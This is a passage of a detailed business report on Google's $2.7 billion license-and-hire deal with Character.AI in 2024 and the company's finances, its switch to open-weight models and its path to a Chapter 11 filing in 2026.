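# Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI and the company's 2026 bankruptcy

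## Character.AI before the deal, 2021 to July 2024

In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a Silicon Valley chatbot company, and to rehire its two founders, both former Google researchers. The company continued without them and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, with an opening bid of $20 million from Disney for a license to some of its technology.

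Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with artificial characters. The name is also commonly used for the company, whose legal name is Character Technologies. Google and Character.AI signed a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* attributes the $2.7 billion figure to a Wall Street Journal report. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that the license was non-exclusive, which means Character.AI still owned the technology and could license it to others. Microsoft and Amazon had set recent precedents. According to The Express Tribune's *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI*, Microsoft paid $650 million in March 2024 to bring over the founders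 and dozens of staff of the startup Inflection, and Amazon hired several founders and employees of another startup, Adept, that June.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in 2026 under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform was still running and would close if no bidder offered to keep it going.

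News coverage of the bankruptcy immediately returned to the Google deal, as McKim (2026) did for NPR in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*. Whether the deal caused the collapse depends in part on how healthy the company was before it received Google's money.

### The founders at Google

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000, where one of his first large projects was the system that corrects misspelled searches. In 2015 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told an audience at Stanford that if anyone in the world was likely to build human-level AI, it was Shazeer.

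Two years later Shazeer and seven co-authors published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which made him famous in the field. The paper introduced the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and other large language models are based. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and each step could begin only after the previous one had finished. A transformer compares every word with every other word and calculates how much weight to give each, an operation called attention. Many chips can make these comparisons at the same time, which made it practical to train much larger models. A footnote in the paper credits Shazeer with the formula for the weights, the idea of running several attention operations side by side, and a way of marking word order.

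Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer, was working on YouTube's systems at Google when, around 2018, he started a side project to build a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation, which he had wanted to do since childhood. The chatbot was first called Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described it publicly. Google's team trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation, then asked human judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures. People scored 86%, and the other chatbots the team tested scored at least 23 points below Meena.

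Shazeer then joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. International Business Times, again following the Journal, mentions a memo in which he predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with up to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, or about fifty times as many as Meena had. The paper lists both founders as authors and notes that they did the work while at Google, which they had left by the time it appeared.

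The fullest account of their exit is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, saying at least once that the program fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed LaMDA on stage in two prerecorded conversations where it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane, but the public still could not use it. When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai asked them in person to stay, without promising to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November.

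Much of this account comes from unnamed people, but neither side seems to dispute its main points. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had barred the chatbot from wider release after many reviews, and defended the decision by citing the difference between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use. Shazeer said in a video interview that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

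### The product and its users

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Users pick a character, or make one by describing its personality in a few words, and exchange messages with it. Some characters imitate real people, such as Elon Musk or Vladimir Putin. Others come from games and cartoons, or represent a type of person, such as a psychologist. One of the most popular mimicked a character from the video game Genshin Impact and had received about 371 million messages, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Approached Startup Character.AI About Acquisition* (2024). In *Character.AI’s Noam Shazeer on what we know about AI*, Garfinkle (2024) describes getting feedback on her published writing from imitations of Stephen King and Joan Didion. She found the characters better at reacting to writing than at producing it.

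Contrary Research, which publishes studies of private companies, reports that Character.AI had 3.5 million daily users in October 2023, who chatted for an average of two hours a day, and six million daily users by July 2024. In June 2024 the service was handling around 20,000 queries a second, roughly a fifth of Google Search's volume. Monthly figures are less certain. Contrary Research gives 30 million monthly users for October 2023, while a company spokesperson told the Journal in September 2024 that there were more than 20 million. More than half of users were aged 18 to 24, and the minimum age was 13 in most of the world.

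Character.AI's servers struggled to keep up with demand. In the summer of 2023, Fortune (2023) found that the website failed to load several times, and the app showed a warning that its servers were under heavy load. The company's first source of income was c.ai+, a subscription launched in May 2023 at about $10 a month, which let users skip the queue. Everyone else could still chat for free.

### Money raised, and money that never came

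While Character.AI's product was still in beta, the founders told venture firms that they wanted as much as $250 million, Victor, Clark and Woo reported for The Information. They raised $150 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, which closed in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Sarah Wang, a partner at the firm, joined the board. Character.AI had 22 employees and no revenue at the time, according to Fox Business' *A 16-month-old chatbot startup with no revenue*. The company raised $193 million in total from venture investors before the Google deal.

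On the day of the March announcement, Character.AI told Reuters that it was already talking to cloud providers about further investment. Hu and Tong (2023) reported that the new money would go on training its own models and on hiring. By late September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI in Funding Talks at More Than $5 Billion Valuation* (2023), the company was in early talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at five times the March valuation or more. In November, *Google in talks to invest in AI startup Character.AI* (Hu, 2023) described a possible investment by Google of hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Character.AI already rented Google's cloud services and trained its models on Google's chips, so it would probably have paid some of any such investment back to Google as rent.

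In the autumn of 2023, Character.AI was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of over $5 billion. The round never happened, according to Goldman (2024), in *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign*, and Contrary Research. Neither source gives a reason, so it is unclear whether the company's accounts put investors off. The company had to get through the following year without the money.

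### Why it kept needing capital

The largest reason was compute, the rented computing capacity on which AI models train and run. Character.AI built its own models, so it had to pay to train them, and each competitive model was expensive to train. Google used 1,024 specialized chips for almost 58 days, or about 59,000 chip-days, to train the largest version of LaMDA. In 2017, training the bigger of the two original transformers had taken eight graphics chips three and a half days. The chips were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but training clearly required far more compute than before. Google could pay for it out of advertising, while Character.AI had to raise the money from investors.

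Character.AI also had to pay for inference, the running of a trained model to answer users. An ordinary website can serve one more visitor for almost nothing, but a chatbot needs new computation for every reply, so its costs rise with use. Character.AI's most devoted users could chat for hours without paying.

By June 2024, according to Contrary Research, the company's engineers had cut the cost of serving users 33-fold, to about one cent per hour of conversation. At that rate, six million daily users chatting for an hour each would cost about $22 million a year to serve. At the two hours a day that Contrary Research reports for late 2023, the cost would be about $44 million. The same source estimates subscription revenue in 2024 at $16.7 million a year, which is what about 139,000 people would pay for a full year's membership. These are rough outside estimates, and the true cost per hour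 may have been lower, but they suggest that subscriptions did not cover the cost of answering messages, let alone salaries or the training of the next model. As of September 2023, the company had no plans to sell advertising. At the time of the bankruptcy, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reported that compute still made up 45% of costs.

Character.AI trained its own models because its founders saw the company as more than an entertainment app. *Personalized Superintelligence Platform Character.AI Secures $150M in Series A Funding*, the 2023 press release carried by MarTech Series, presents a new model that could also help with productivity. Shazeer told Forbes that year that the company's new models would bring it closer to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do important tasks at least as well as a person. In the summer of 2024,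 he told Garfinkle that he did not particularly care about AI that could do absolutely everything a person can.

Training its own models became harder for Character.AI to justify as good models became available elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. A company that starts from such a model still pays for inference but avoids the cost of training one from scratch. Competitors could use these models instead of paying to develop their own. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reported that Character.AI itself switched to open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 after the deal. Goldman counted half a dozen companion apps by mid-2024, saw little to stop more from appearing, and noted that Meta had launched its own AI characters.

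### Looking for a partner

PYMNTS's *Chatbot Maker Character.ai Discussing Potential Partnerships With Meta, xAI* relays a Financial Times report from May 24, 2024, that Character.AI had held exploratory talks with Meta and with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about training models together. These talks concerned research, not a sale. On July 1 The Information reported that Character.AI's early lead had shrunk and that it was weighing deals with Google and Meta. According to a summary of the news by the investing platform LongPort, the arrangement under discussion would have Character.AI share some of its intellectual property in return for the use of a partner's computing resources, which is in outline a licensing deal with compute in place of cash.

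At the end of July, The Information reported that xAI had considered buying Character.AI and that nothing had yet come of the earlier partnership talks. Musk denied the report, but Bloomberg's sources said that xAI had approached the company about a deal, though they could not say how far it had gone. The Journal later reported that Shazeer had spoken that year with Meta and other potential buyers, and that the company had struggled to meet its development costs without steady revenue. None of these reports describes a firm offer, so it is unknown whether an ordinary sale was possible or what the price would have been. The Decoder doubted that Character.AI could have lasted on its own, given the cost of AI development and the strength of the competition. That doubt seems fair on the numbers above, because even before Google took anyone away, the company depended on money that it had spent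 most of a year failing to raise.

Garfinkle's interview with Shazeer came out on the morning of August 2, 2024, and by that evening Google had announced that Shazeer was returning. In the interview, recorded a few weeks earlier, Shazeer predicted unimaginable applications in 2025 and 2026 and said that Character.AI would do its best to be the place where people used them.

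## The August 2024 deal: what Google paid for and who received the money

Character.AI announced the deal in a blog post on Friday, August 2, 2024, and gave no price. In the post, which VentureBeat quoted, the company said it would license its language models to Google in exchange for "increased funding". Shazeer, De Freitas and part of the research team would move to Google, while most employees would stay. Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel, would become interim chief executive.

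At a staff meeting that day, the company's leaders said investors would receive about $88 per share, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. Google had not disclosed the total it paid when Axios published *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) on August 5. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported a total of $2.7 billion in Kruppa and Thomas's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* (2024). The Information (2024) reported on October 30 that Google had confirmed the figure.

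The most authoritative description of the deal is a short note in the July-to-September quarterly report of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2024). Alphabet paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in cash and canceled its "convertible instruments", which could have turned into shares. In return, it received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's then-current language-model technology, and it hired some of the company's employees. Alphabet's revenue that quarter was $88.3 billion, so the cash payment equaled slightly less than three days' revenue.

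### The license

The word "current" in Alphabet's note limits what Google received. Capital Brief, an Australian business news site, calls it a one-time license, and EM360Tech, a technology news site, describes a one-off license to the models as they were at the time. By these accounts, Google had no claim to anything Character.AI developed later. Perella told the Financial Times that he hoped to sign more licensing deals. Google's license was non-exclusive, so Disney could bid for a license two years later.

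Google's reason for wanting the models is less clear. People who worked on AI at Google did not know what the company would do with them, according to a newspaper article reposted by the blogger paserbyp (2024). Google already had its own models, called Gemini, and the researchers it hired from Character.AI were to work on those. The license may have been useful even if Google never ran Character.AI's models, because engineers who change employers can expose the new one to claims that they brought trade secrets with them, and a license to the old employer's technology removes much of that risk. This is a common reason for pairing a license with a group hire, but neither company gave it as a reason for this deal.

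Character.AI was about to stop relying on the models it had licensed to Google. In its blog post, quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, the company said it would use its own or outside models and put more resources into post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. At the staff meeting, however, its leaders announced a switch to open models. The company therefore kept ownership of technology that it no longer planned to build its product on, and language models lose value quickly once better ones appear.

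### The people

Google hired the two founders and about 30 researchers. Accounts differ on how many employees remained. TechYes reports that roughly 140 stayed, which implies a staff of about 170 before the deal. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* puts the staff before the deal at about 130, which would leave only about 100. Capital Brief and EM360Tech both report that Google took 20% of the staff. That fits the higher count better, since 32 people out of 172 is 19% and 32 out of 130 is 25%. About 140 is therefore the best available figure for the number of employees when Perella took over.

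Character.AI lost only a fifth of its staff, but that fifth included both founders and much of the team that had built the models. Many people at Google saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment, according to the Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* (2024). Google co-founder Sergey Brin played a key role in arranging it. Kruppa and Thomas write that Character.AI was struggling when Google stepped in and that Shazeer's return was a condition of the license.

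Axios gave a different reason for the founders to make the deal. It said that many trained engineers who run AI startups do not want to spend their time raising money, even when investors are willing to provide it. The two explanations are compatible, because raising hundreds of millions of dollars for computing is a heavy burden on a founder who would rather do research, especially after a funding round has failed. Axios also recalled that in 2023 De Freitas had dismissed the risk of competition from his former employer because "Google will never do anything fun."

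### What Alphabet's accounts show

Alphabet recorded the deal as a business combination, the accounting term for a transaction in which a buyer gains control of a business. A business in this sense can be a group of people and the technology they work with, so Alphabet could record the deal this way without owning any part of Character.AI.

In a business combination, the buyer values each asset it can identify, such as a license, and records the rest of the price as goodwill. Alphabet recorded $413 million of intangible assets and $2.7 billion of goodwill, so identifiable assets made up only about 13% of the total. Accounting rules do not allow a buyer to record an acquired workforce as a separate asset, so the value of the researchers went into goodwill.

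These figures fit the view inside Google that the money was mainly for Shazeer, but they do not prove it, because goodwill also includes the gains the buyer expects from combining what it acquired with its existing business. Alphabet assigned most of the goodwill to Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, and a smaller part to Google Cloud.

The accounts also suggest that Google gave up more than the $2.7 billion in cash. They record about $3.1 billion in goodwill and intangible assets, roughly $400 million more than the cash. In this kind of accounting, the recorded value of what a buyer receives, minus any liabilities it takes on, should equal the value of what it gives. The gap most likely reflects the convertible instruments that Google canceled, but Alphabet did not state their value. Rounding alone could move the $400 million estimate by tens of millions of dollars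 either way.

Calcalist's *Google's $2.7B AI deal with Noam Shazeer's Character.AI draws DOJ attention* also mentions Google's investment talks of November 2023. Given those instruments, the talks probably led to an investment, though Alphabet gave neither its date nor its original size. If so, Character.AI received some money from Google after its 2023 round and before Google hired its founders.

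### Who received the cash

Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in cash and acquired no shares. Investors sold their shares at a price per share that valued the whole company at $2.5 billion. TechYes describes Google as paying the investors, while EM360Tech reports that Character.AI used Google's money to buy them out. Alphabet's note supports EM360Tech's account, since it lists Character.AI as the recipient.

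The price of $88 a share was about 2.5 times what investors had paid in March 2023, which puts the earlier price at around $35. An investor who put in $10 million in March 2023 would have received about $25 million 17 months later, equivalent to a gain of about 91% a year. The whole $150 million round would have become about $375 million if everyone in it sold at that price.

According to MarTech Series, the investors who joined Andreessen Horowitz in that round included Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software site GitHub, as well as Elad Gil, SV Angel and A Capital. Earlier investors, who bought in when the company was worth less, presumably made a larger multiple. The venture firm Homebrew, another backer, publicly thanked Shazeer and his team. Homebrew's *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024) notes that the firm's partners also owned Google shares from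 their time as employees there, so they were in a small way on both sides of the transaction.

The return was good for such a short period, but the price was about half the valuation the company had sought in autumn 2023.

Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to the Journal's reporting, cited in Entrepreneur's *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*. None of the 2024 accounts gives a figure for De Freitas or for employees who owned shares. That description puts Shazeer's share below $1 billion, so his share and the 2023 investors' $375 million total less than $1.4 billion. About half of Google's cash, and possibly more, therefore went to earlier investors, De Freitas, other shareholders, taxes and the company itself. Neither Google nor Character.AI disclosed the proportions at the time.

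### What stayed with the company

Character.AI kept its app, website, brand and users, about 140 employees, and ownership of its technology. After buying out the investors, the company distributed its ownership among the employees in what EM360Tech calls a co-operative. Perella called this a "very unique structure and maybe unheard of in Silicon Valley".

The company kept some of Google's cash, but its announcement, Alphabet's filing and the 2024 press reports do not state how much. The closest thing to a figure is Perella's statement to the Financial Times that the deal had left the company enough money to operate for 18 months.

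Subtracting $2.5 billion from $2.7 billion suggests that $200 million remained, but this estimate is unreliable. It assumes that the company bought every share at the full price, although employees ended up owning the business, and it ignores any tax due on the payment. Perella's 18 months provide a second estimate. The company was losing $8 million a month in 2026, and 18 months at that rate would use up $144 million, though its losses in 2024 may have been quite different. Both estimates are rough, but both are well under a tenth of what Google paid.

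Most of the money probably passed through Character.AI to its shareholders, leaving the company less rich in August 2024 than the headline price suggests. That matters for the later argument about whether the deal caused the collapse. The deal did give the company time. Perella's 18 months, counted from the announcement, ended in February 2026, eight months before the bankruptcy filing.

The buyout also left Character.AI's venture backers with less reason to rescue the company if the money ran out. Venture firms often put more into a struggling startup to protect what they have already invested, but these backers had taken their profit. The company's employees could hardly have paid a large computing bill themselves. Perella said he planned to raise venture capital again, which meant persuading investors to back a company without its founders.

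### Why Google did not need approval first

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before most large acquisitions. In 2024 the threshold was generally $119.5 million. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate further. An in-depth review can take many months, during which the buyer cannot take over the business and key employees may leave.

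Google paid more than 20 times the threshold, but the duty to notify also depends on what the buyer acquires. The law covers purchases of voting shares and assets, and Google bought no shares. The agencies treat an exclusive license as an asset purchase, because the original owner can no longer use the technology or license it to others, but they generally do not treat a non-exclusive license that way. Hiring people is not an asset purchase either, however many leave together. Each part of the deal could therefore fall outside the notification rules, even though together they gave Google much of what it might have wanted from buying the company.

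According to the article that paserbyp reposted, such deals appeal to large companies partly because they can bring in sought-after researchers from struggling startups without waiting for approval. The deal may also have had a tax advantage. Alphabet reported that it could deduct the goodwill for tax purposes, which a buyer of a company's shares normally cannot do. US law spreads such deductions over 15 years, and at the 21% corporate tax rate they would save Alphabet roughly $570 million in total.

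The Justice Department can challenge a transaction that harms competition, whatever its size or form, even if the parties avoided the notification process. Federal rules also allow the antitrust agencies to disregard the form of a deal if the parties devised that form to avoid giving notice, and to judge the deal by its substance.

### The antitrust inquiries

*Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining the Character.AI deal on both grounds. According to people with knowledge of the civil investigation, officials had told Google they were looking at whether it had structured the agreement to avoid formal merger review. The department had not accused Google of wrongdoing, and the article noted that the investigation was at an early stage and might never lead to a case.

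Peter Schottenfels, a Google spokesman, said that Google was always happy to answer regulators' questions. He said of Character.AI that "we have no ownership stake and they remain a separate company."

Both statements were accurate, and they are Google's best defense. Character.AI continued to run its own service under its own management, and it could have licensed the same models to one of Google's competitors. A purchase would have ended that independence. But the deal gave the sellers most of what a purchase would have, since the investors left with cash at a price based on the whole company's value. It also took the founders out of a business that competed with Google for users and researchers. The department would need evidence about Google's purpose to show that it had evaded review, and Google could have chosen the arrangement for its speed and tax benefits instead.

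By the summer of 2024, before Google signed its deal, the FTC was already looking into similar agreements between Microsoft and Inflection and between Amazon and Adept. In September, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with its license, counted as a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. Companies kept using the structure despite the scrutiny. In late August 2024, Entrepreneur reported, Amazon licensed models from the robotics startup Covariant and hired its co-founders.

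The Justice Department was also suing Google, and federal judges had found that the company held illegal monopolies in online search and in advertising technology. In the search case, Sisco reported, the department asked the judge for the power to examine any AI-related acquisition by Google, including those too small for formal review. Under such a power, Google could still have argued that a non-exclusive license and job offers were not an acquisition.

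## The company after its founders left, August 2024 to August 2026

A few days after the deal, about 100 Character.AI employees attended a staff retreat at a resort in Napa, California. Dominic Perella, the new interim chief executive, was prepared for them to yell at him, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). Perella was a former executive at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and the employees had known him only as Character.AI's general counsel. They pressed him about the company's future.

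Perella had a popular app and, by his own estimate, enough money for 18 months, but the app's user growth had slowed. Huang and Martineau's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* describes messages from September 2024 in which he told staff that the sharp slowdown was partly due to the start of the school year. The founders' departure is an unlikely cause, because they had left only weeks before and users of a chat app have little reason to notice who runs it.

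The platform had about 20 million monthly users in February 2025, roughly the number a spokesperson had given the previous September. By the time of the bankruptcy it had about 12 million, according to court filings that Rijo read. The company had meanwhile stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Rijo points out that the filings do not date the 12 million figure, so it is unclear how much of the decline the restriction caused.

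### From its own models to open-weight ones

Under its founders, Character.AI took what The Decoder calls a "full-stack" approach, doing both pre-training and post-training itself. In pre-training, the earlier stage, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage uses most of the computing and requires a team of specialists.

After the deal, Character.AI continued only its post-training work. It adapted open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to play characters, and ran these models on rented chips.

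The timing makes the switch look like a consequence of the deal, and PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* links it to the departure of the founders and technical leaders. Perella instead blamed the expense, telling the Financial Times, as quoted by EM360Tech, that "It got insanely expensive to train frontier models" and that even a very large startup budget could hardly cover it. Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* lists the better-funded competitors he had in mind as Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

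Both explanations are probably right. Character.AI had just lost the people who built its models, so it would have struggled to train another competitive one, and it could not have paid for one after failing to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. It had talked to Meta and xAI about training models together in the spring of 2024, so it was looking for someone to share the cost before Google hired anyone. The deal ended its work on training its own models, but the founders would have had trouble continuing that work even without the deal.

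The switch helped cut the company's compute spending from an average of $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million a month in 2025, a saving of about $46 million a year. Moving inference to cheaper chips also contributed. The 2024 average includes five months after the deal, so the company may have spent more than $13.8 million a month before its founders left.

In 2025, when the company was no longer pre-training models, it spent about $120 million on compute. Serving six million daily users would have cost only $22–44 million a year at the one cent per hour of conversation that its engineers had reportedly reached by June 2024. The one-cent figure may have covered only part of the real cost, and newer features such as video need computing too. Open-weight models may also have been more expensive to run, because engineers who adapt someone else's model have to accept most of its design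 and can't shape it from the start to be cheap to serve.

### What the switch did to the company's technology

In March 2023 Sarah Wang, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who joined Character.AI's board, explained why her firm valued the company so highly. She wrote that good training data was limited, and that companies able to feed their users' activity back into their own model would be among the biggest winners. She called this a "magical data feedback loop". In 2025 Futurism argued that Character.AI had undercut this promise by giving up its own models.

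That criticism is mostly fair, but Character.AI could still use conversations in post-training, so part of the loop survived. The company no longer had exclusive use of its underlying model. A rival could download the same version of Llama and would lack only the conversations and the experience of adapting a model to role-play. Those advantages were smaller than owning a leading model, and a large competitor with its own users could build them up in time.

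Perella hoped for more licensing deals, but the switch ended pre-training, so the company could offer only its aging language models, which Google had already licensed. Chief executive Colin Adams later named subscriptions and advertising as the main sources of revenue, which suggests that any other licensing income before the autumn of 2026 was small. When PYMNTS described what a buyer would get in 2025, it mentioned the app, the website and their characters, but no models.

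By then the company's value lay mostly in its audience and in what it knew about entertaining them, so its prospects depended on the app, which was expensive to run and the subject of the lawsuits against the company.

### Anand and the entertainment plan

Karandeep Anand became chief executive in June 2025. CNN (2025) reported that he had spent 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, where he was head of business products, and had advised Character.AI's board before taking the job. He had also been an executive at Brex, a financial technology company. His background was in products and advertising, and he set out to make money from the app.

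Anand told Wired that the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations to artificial general intelligence. He said of their goal of bringing personalized superintelligence to everyone, "We are no longer doing that," and added that the decision had given the company clarity and focus. The decision was little surprise because Perella had largely abandoned the race to build models in 2024, but Anand also dropped the ambition that had justified the founders' spending on research.

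He proposed interactive entertainment instead, telling CNN that people should create stories with AI characters rather than passively consume "brain rot" on social media. In August 2025 the company launched a feed where users could share AI-generated videos and work on content together, and it sold advertising to brands such as Yelp and the comics platform Webtoon. By 2026 he was describing the app to Hollywood studios as a cross between the gaming platform Roblox, TikTok and the story-sharing site Wattpad.

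In that year's interview with themediabrain, *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand called the Google agreement "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal". In his view, it had helped Google improve its Gemini models and had nothing to do with the app or his plans for it. He was trying to win over studios at the time and had every reason to present the company as undamaged, but his description fits how the business worked by then. An entertainment app built on other companies' models needed revenue to grow faster than its computing costs, and did not need Shazeer the way a research company did.

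### Costs, revenue and losses

The best evidence on the company's finances is a sworn declaration that Adams, Anand's successor, signed on October 13, 2026, the day after the bankruptcy filing. Anand was still in charge that May, so Adams had not managed the company for most of the period he described. Adams was also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser, and he wrote the declaration to support the company's requests to the court, including its plan for a sale. His figures are probably reliable, since he gave them under oath, but his explanations deserve more caution.

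Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats his figures for compute and pay, and Rijo gives those for subscriptions and advertising. The table shows them in millions of dollars a month, with a dash where these reports give no figure.

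| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 13.8 | 10 | 7.0 (January–August average) |
| Pay and benefits | – | – | 2.5 (January–August average) |
| Subscriptions | 0.6 (January) | – | 2.8 (August) |
| Advertising | none | 0.5 (July) | 2.5 (August) |
| Total revenue | – | – | 5.3 (August) |
| Operating loss | – | – | 8–9 (August) |

The two averages for 2026 come from eight-month totals of $56.1 million for compute and $19.7 million for pay.

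Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8–9 million imply that the company's costs in August 2026 were $13.3–14.3 million. Average monthly compute spending of $7.0 million would be 49–53% of that, but Rijo gives the share as 45%. August's compute bill may have been below average, at about $6.0–6.4 million, which would make sense for a company that was still cutting costs. Or the 45% may cover all eight months from January to August. Total costs for that period would then be about $125 million, or $15.6 million a month, and August's costs would have been below the average. In each case, the company spent more on compute than it earned from users and advertisers.

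Compute and pay together came to about $9.5 million a month, which leaves $3.8–4.8 million of August's costs for everything else, including marketing and legal fees. Without legal fees or any other costs besides compute and pay, the company would still have lost about $4.2 million a month. Koebler reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, and these figures support that.

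August's revenue was about 44 cents for each of the 12 million monthly users, and costs were at least $1.11 per user. Adams reported that active users spent an average of about two hours a day on the platform. If all 12 million had done so every day, their use would have totaled about 720 million hours a month, and compute would have cost roughly one cent an hour. Many monthly users do not open an app every day, so the true cost per hour was probably higher. Even at one cent an hour, compute for a user who chatted two hours a day would have cost 60 cents a month, and most users paid nothing.

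Subscriptions rose almost fivefold between January 2024 and August 2026, which Adams attributed to marketing and other efforts. PYMNTS, citing The Information, put total revenue in July 2025 at about $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. By August 2026 it had more than doubled to $5.3 million a month. Advertising accounted for about $2 million of the $2.8 million increase, helped by a new revenue-sharing agreement with a large online advertising company in March 2026. The company also introduced in-app purchases in early 2026, but subscriptions and advertising add up to $5.3 million, so the purchases brought in very little unless the company counted them as subscriptions.

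Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI had been an early leader in this market, but at August's rate its subscriptions would bring in $8.4 million a quarter, less than 6% of the first-quarter total.

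### What was already wrong before the deal

Adams wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability", but the company's finances improved after the founders left. In January 2024, seven months before the deal, it took in $0.6 million from subscriptions and, if its compute bill was near the average for the year, spent 23 times as much on compute. By August 2026, compute cost about 1.3 times total revenue. Adams described the loss of $8–9 million a month as an improvement.

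The company had needed outside money for just as long. In the summer of 2023, four months after announcing its $150 million round, it was talking to investors about another. Victor and Clark explained in *Character.AI in Talks to Raise Funding as Meta Platforms Tests Rival* that new capital could help the company meet soaring demand for chatbots that took a lot of computing to run. The $193 million it raised from venture investors over its whole life would have paid for 14 months of compute at the 2024 rate.

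Google's money postponed a crisis. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, calls it a lifeline, and the later accounts give a better idea of how much the company kept after buying out its investors. If compute cost $10 million a month for the rest of 2024, the company spent about $226 million on it between August 2024 and August 2026. Pay at the 2026 rate adds about $60 million. Revenue over those 25 months was probably around $75 million, assuming steady growth between the known points and a starting level close to Contrary Research's estimate for 2024. On these estimates, compute and pay exceeded revenue by about $210 million, before legal fees and marketing.

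Unpaid bills covered some of that gap, since the company owed more than $50 million when it filed. But it probably still had around $200 million or more to spend after the buyout, including anything left from its earlier funding. That is close to the higher of the two estimates based on the 2024 reports, and the money lasted a little over two years.

The company also shrank after the deal, from about 140 employees in August 2024 to about 70 a year later. It cut some jobs to save money, and Adams wrote that many employees quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability". The loss of the founders, the lawsuits that began in October 2024 or the shrinking bank balance could have prompted these doubts. Press reports on the declaration do not date the resignations, so they cannot show which mattered most. Employees owned the company by then, which would normally be a reason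 to stay, but their shares would be worth something only if it became profitable or found a buyer. Those who left presumably doubted that it would do either.

The company's official explanations cite both old and new problems. In its blog post, *An Update on Character.ai*, it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application quoted by Bot Mutiny, it listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360 summarized the company's explanation as high development costs. The company did not blame the Google deal in any of these statements. The omission proves little, because the company was asking the court for permission to sell its assets and had no need to revisit a 2024 decision.

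### The search for money or a buyer

Perella had said in 2024 that he planned to raise venture capital again. By August 2025, Anand's team was talking to investors about raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, while also discussing a sale with bankers and possible buyers. That valuation was well under half the $2.5 billion at which the company had bought out its investors a year earlier. PYMNTS calculated that $1 billion was 33 times recent revenue, a multiple roughly in line with those of other AI apps. But that comparison leaves out costs, and Character.AI was spending about four times its revenue on compute alone. At that rate, $300 million would have paid for two and a half years of compute.

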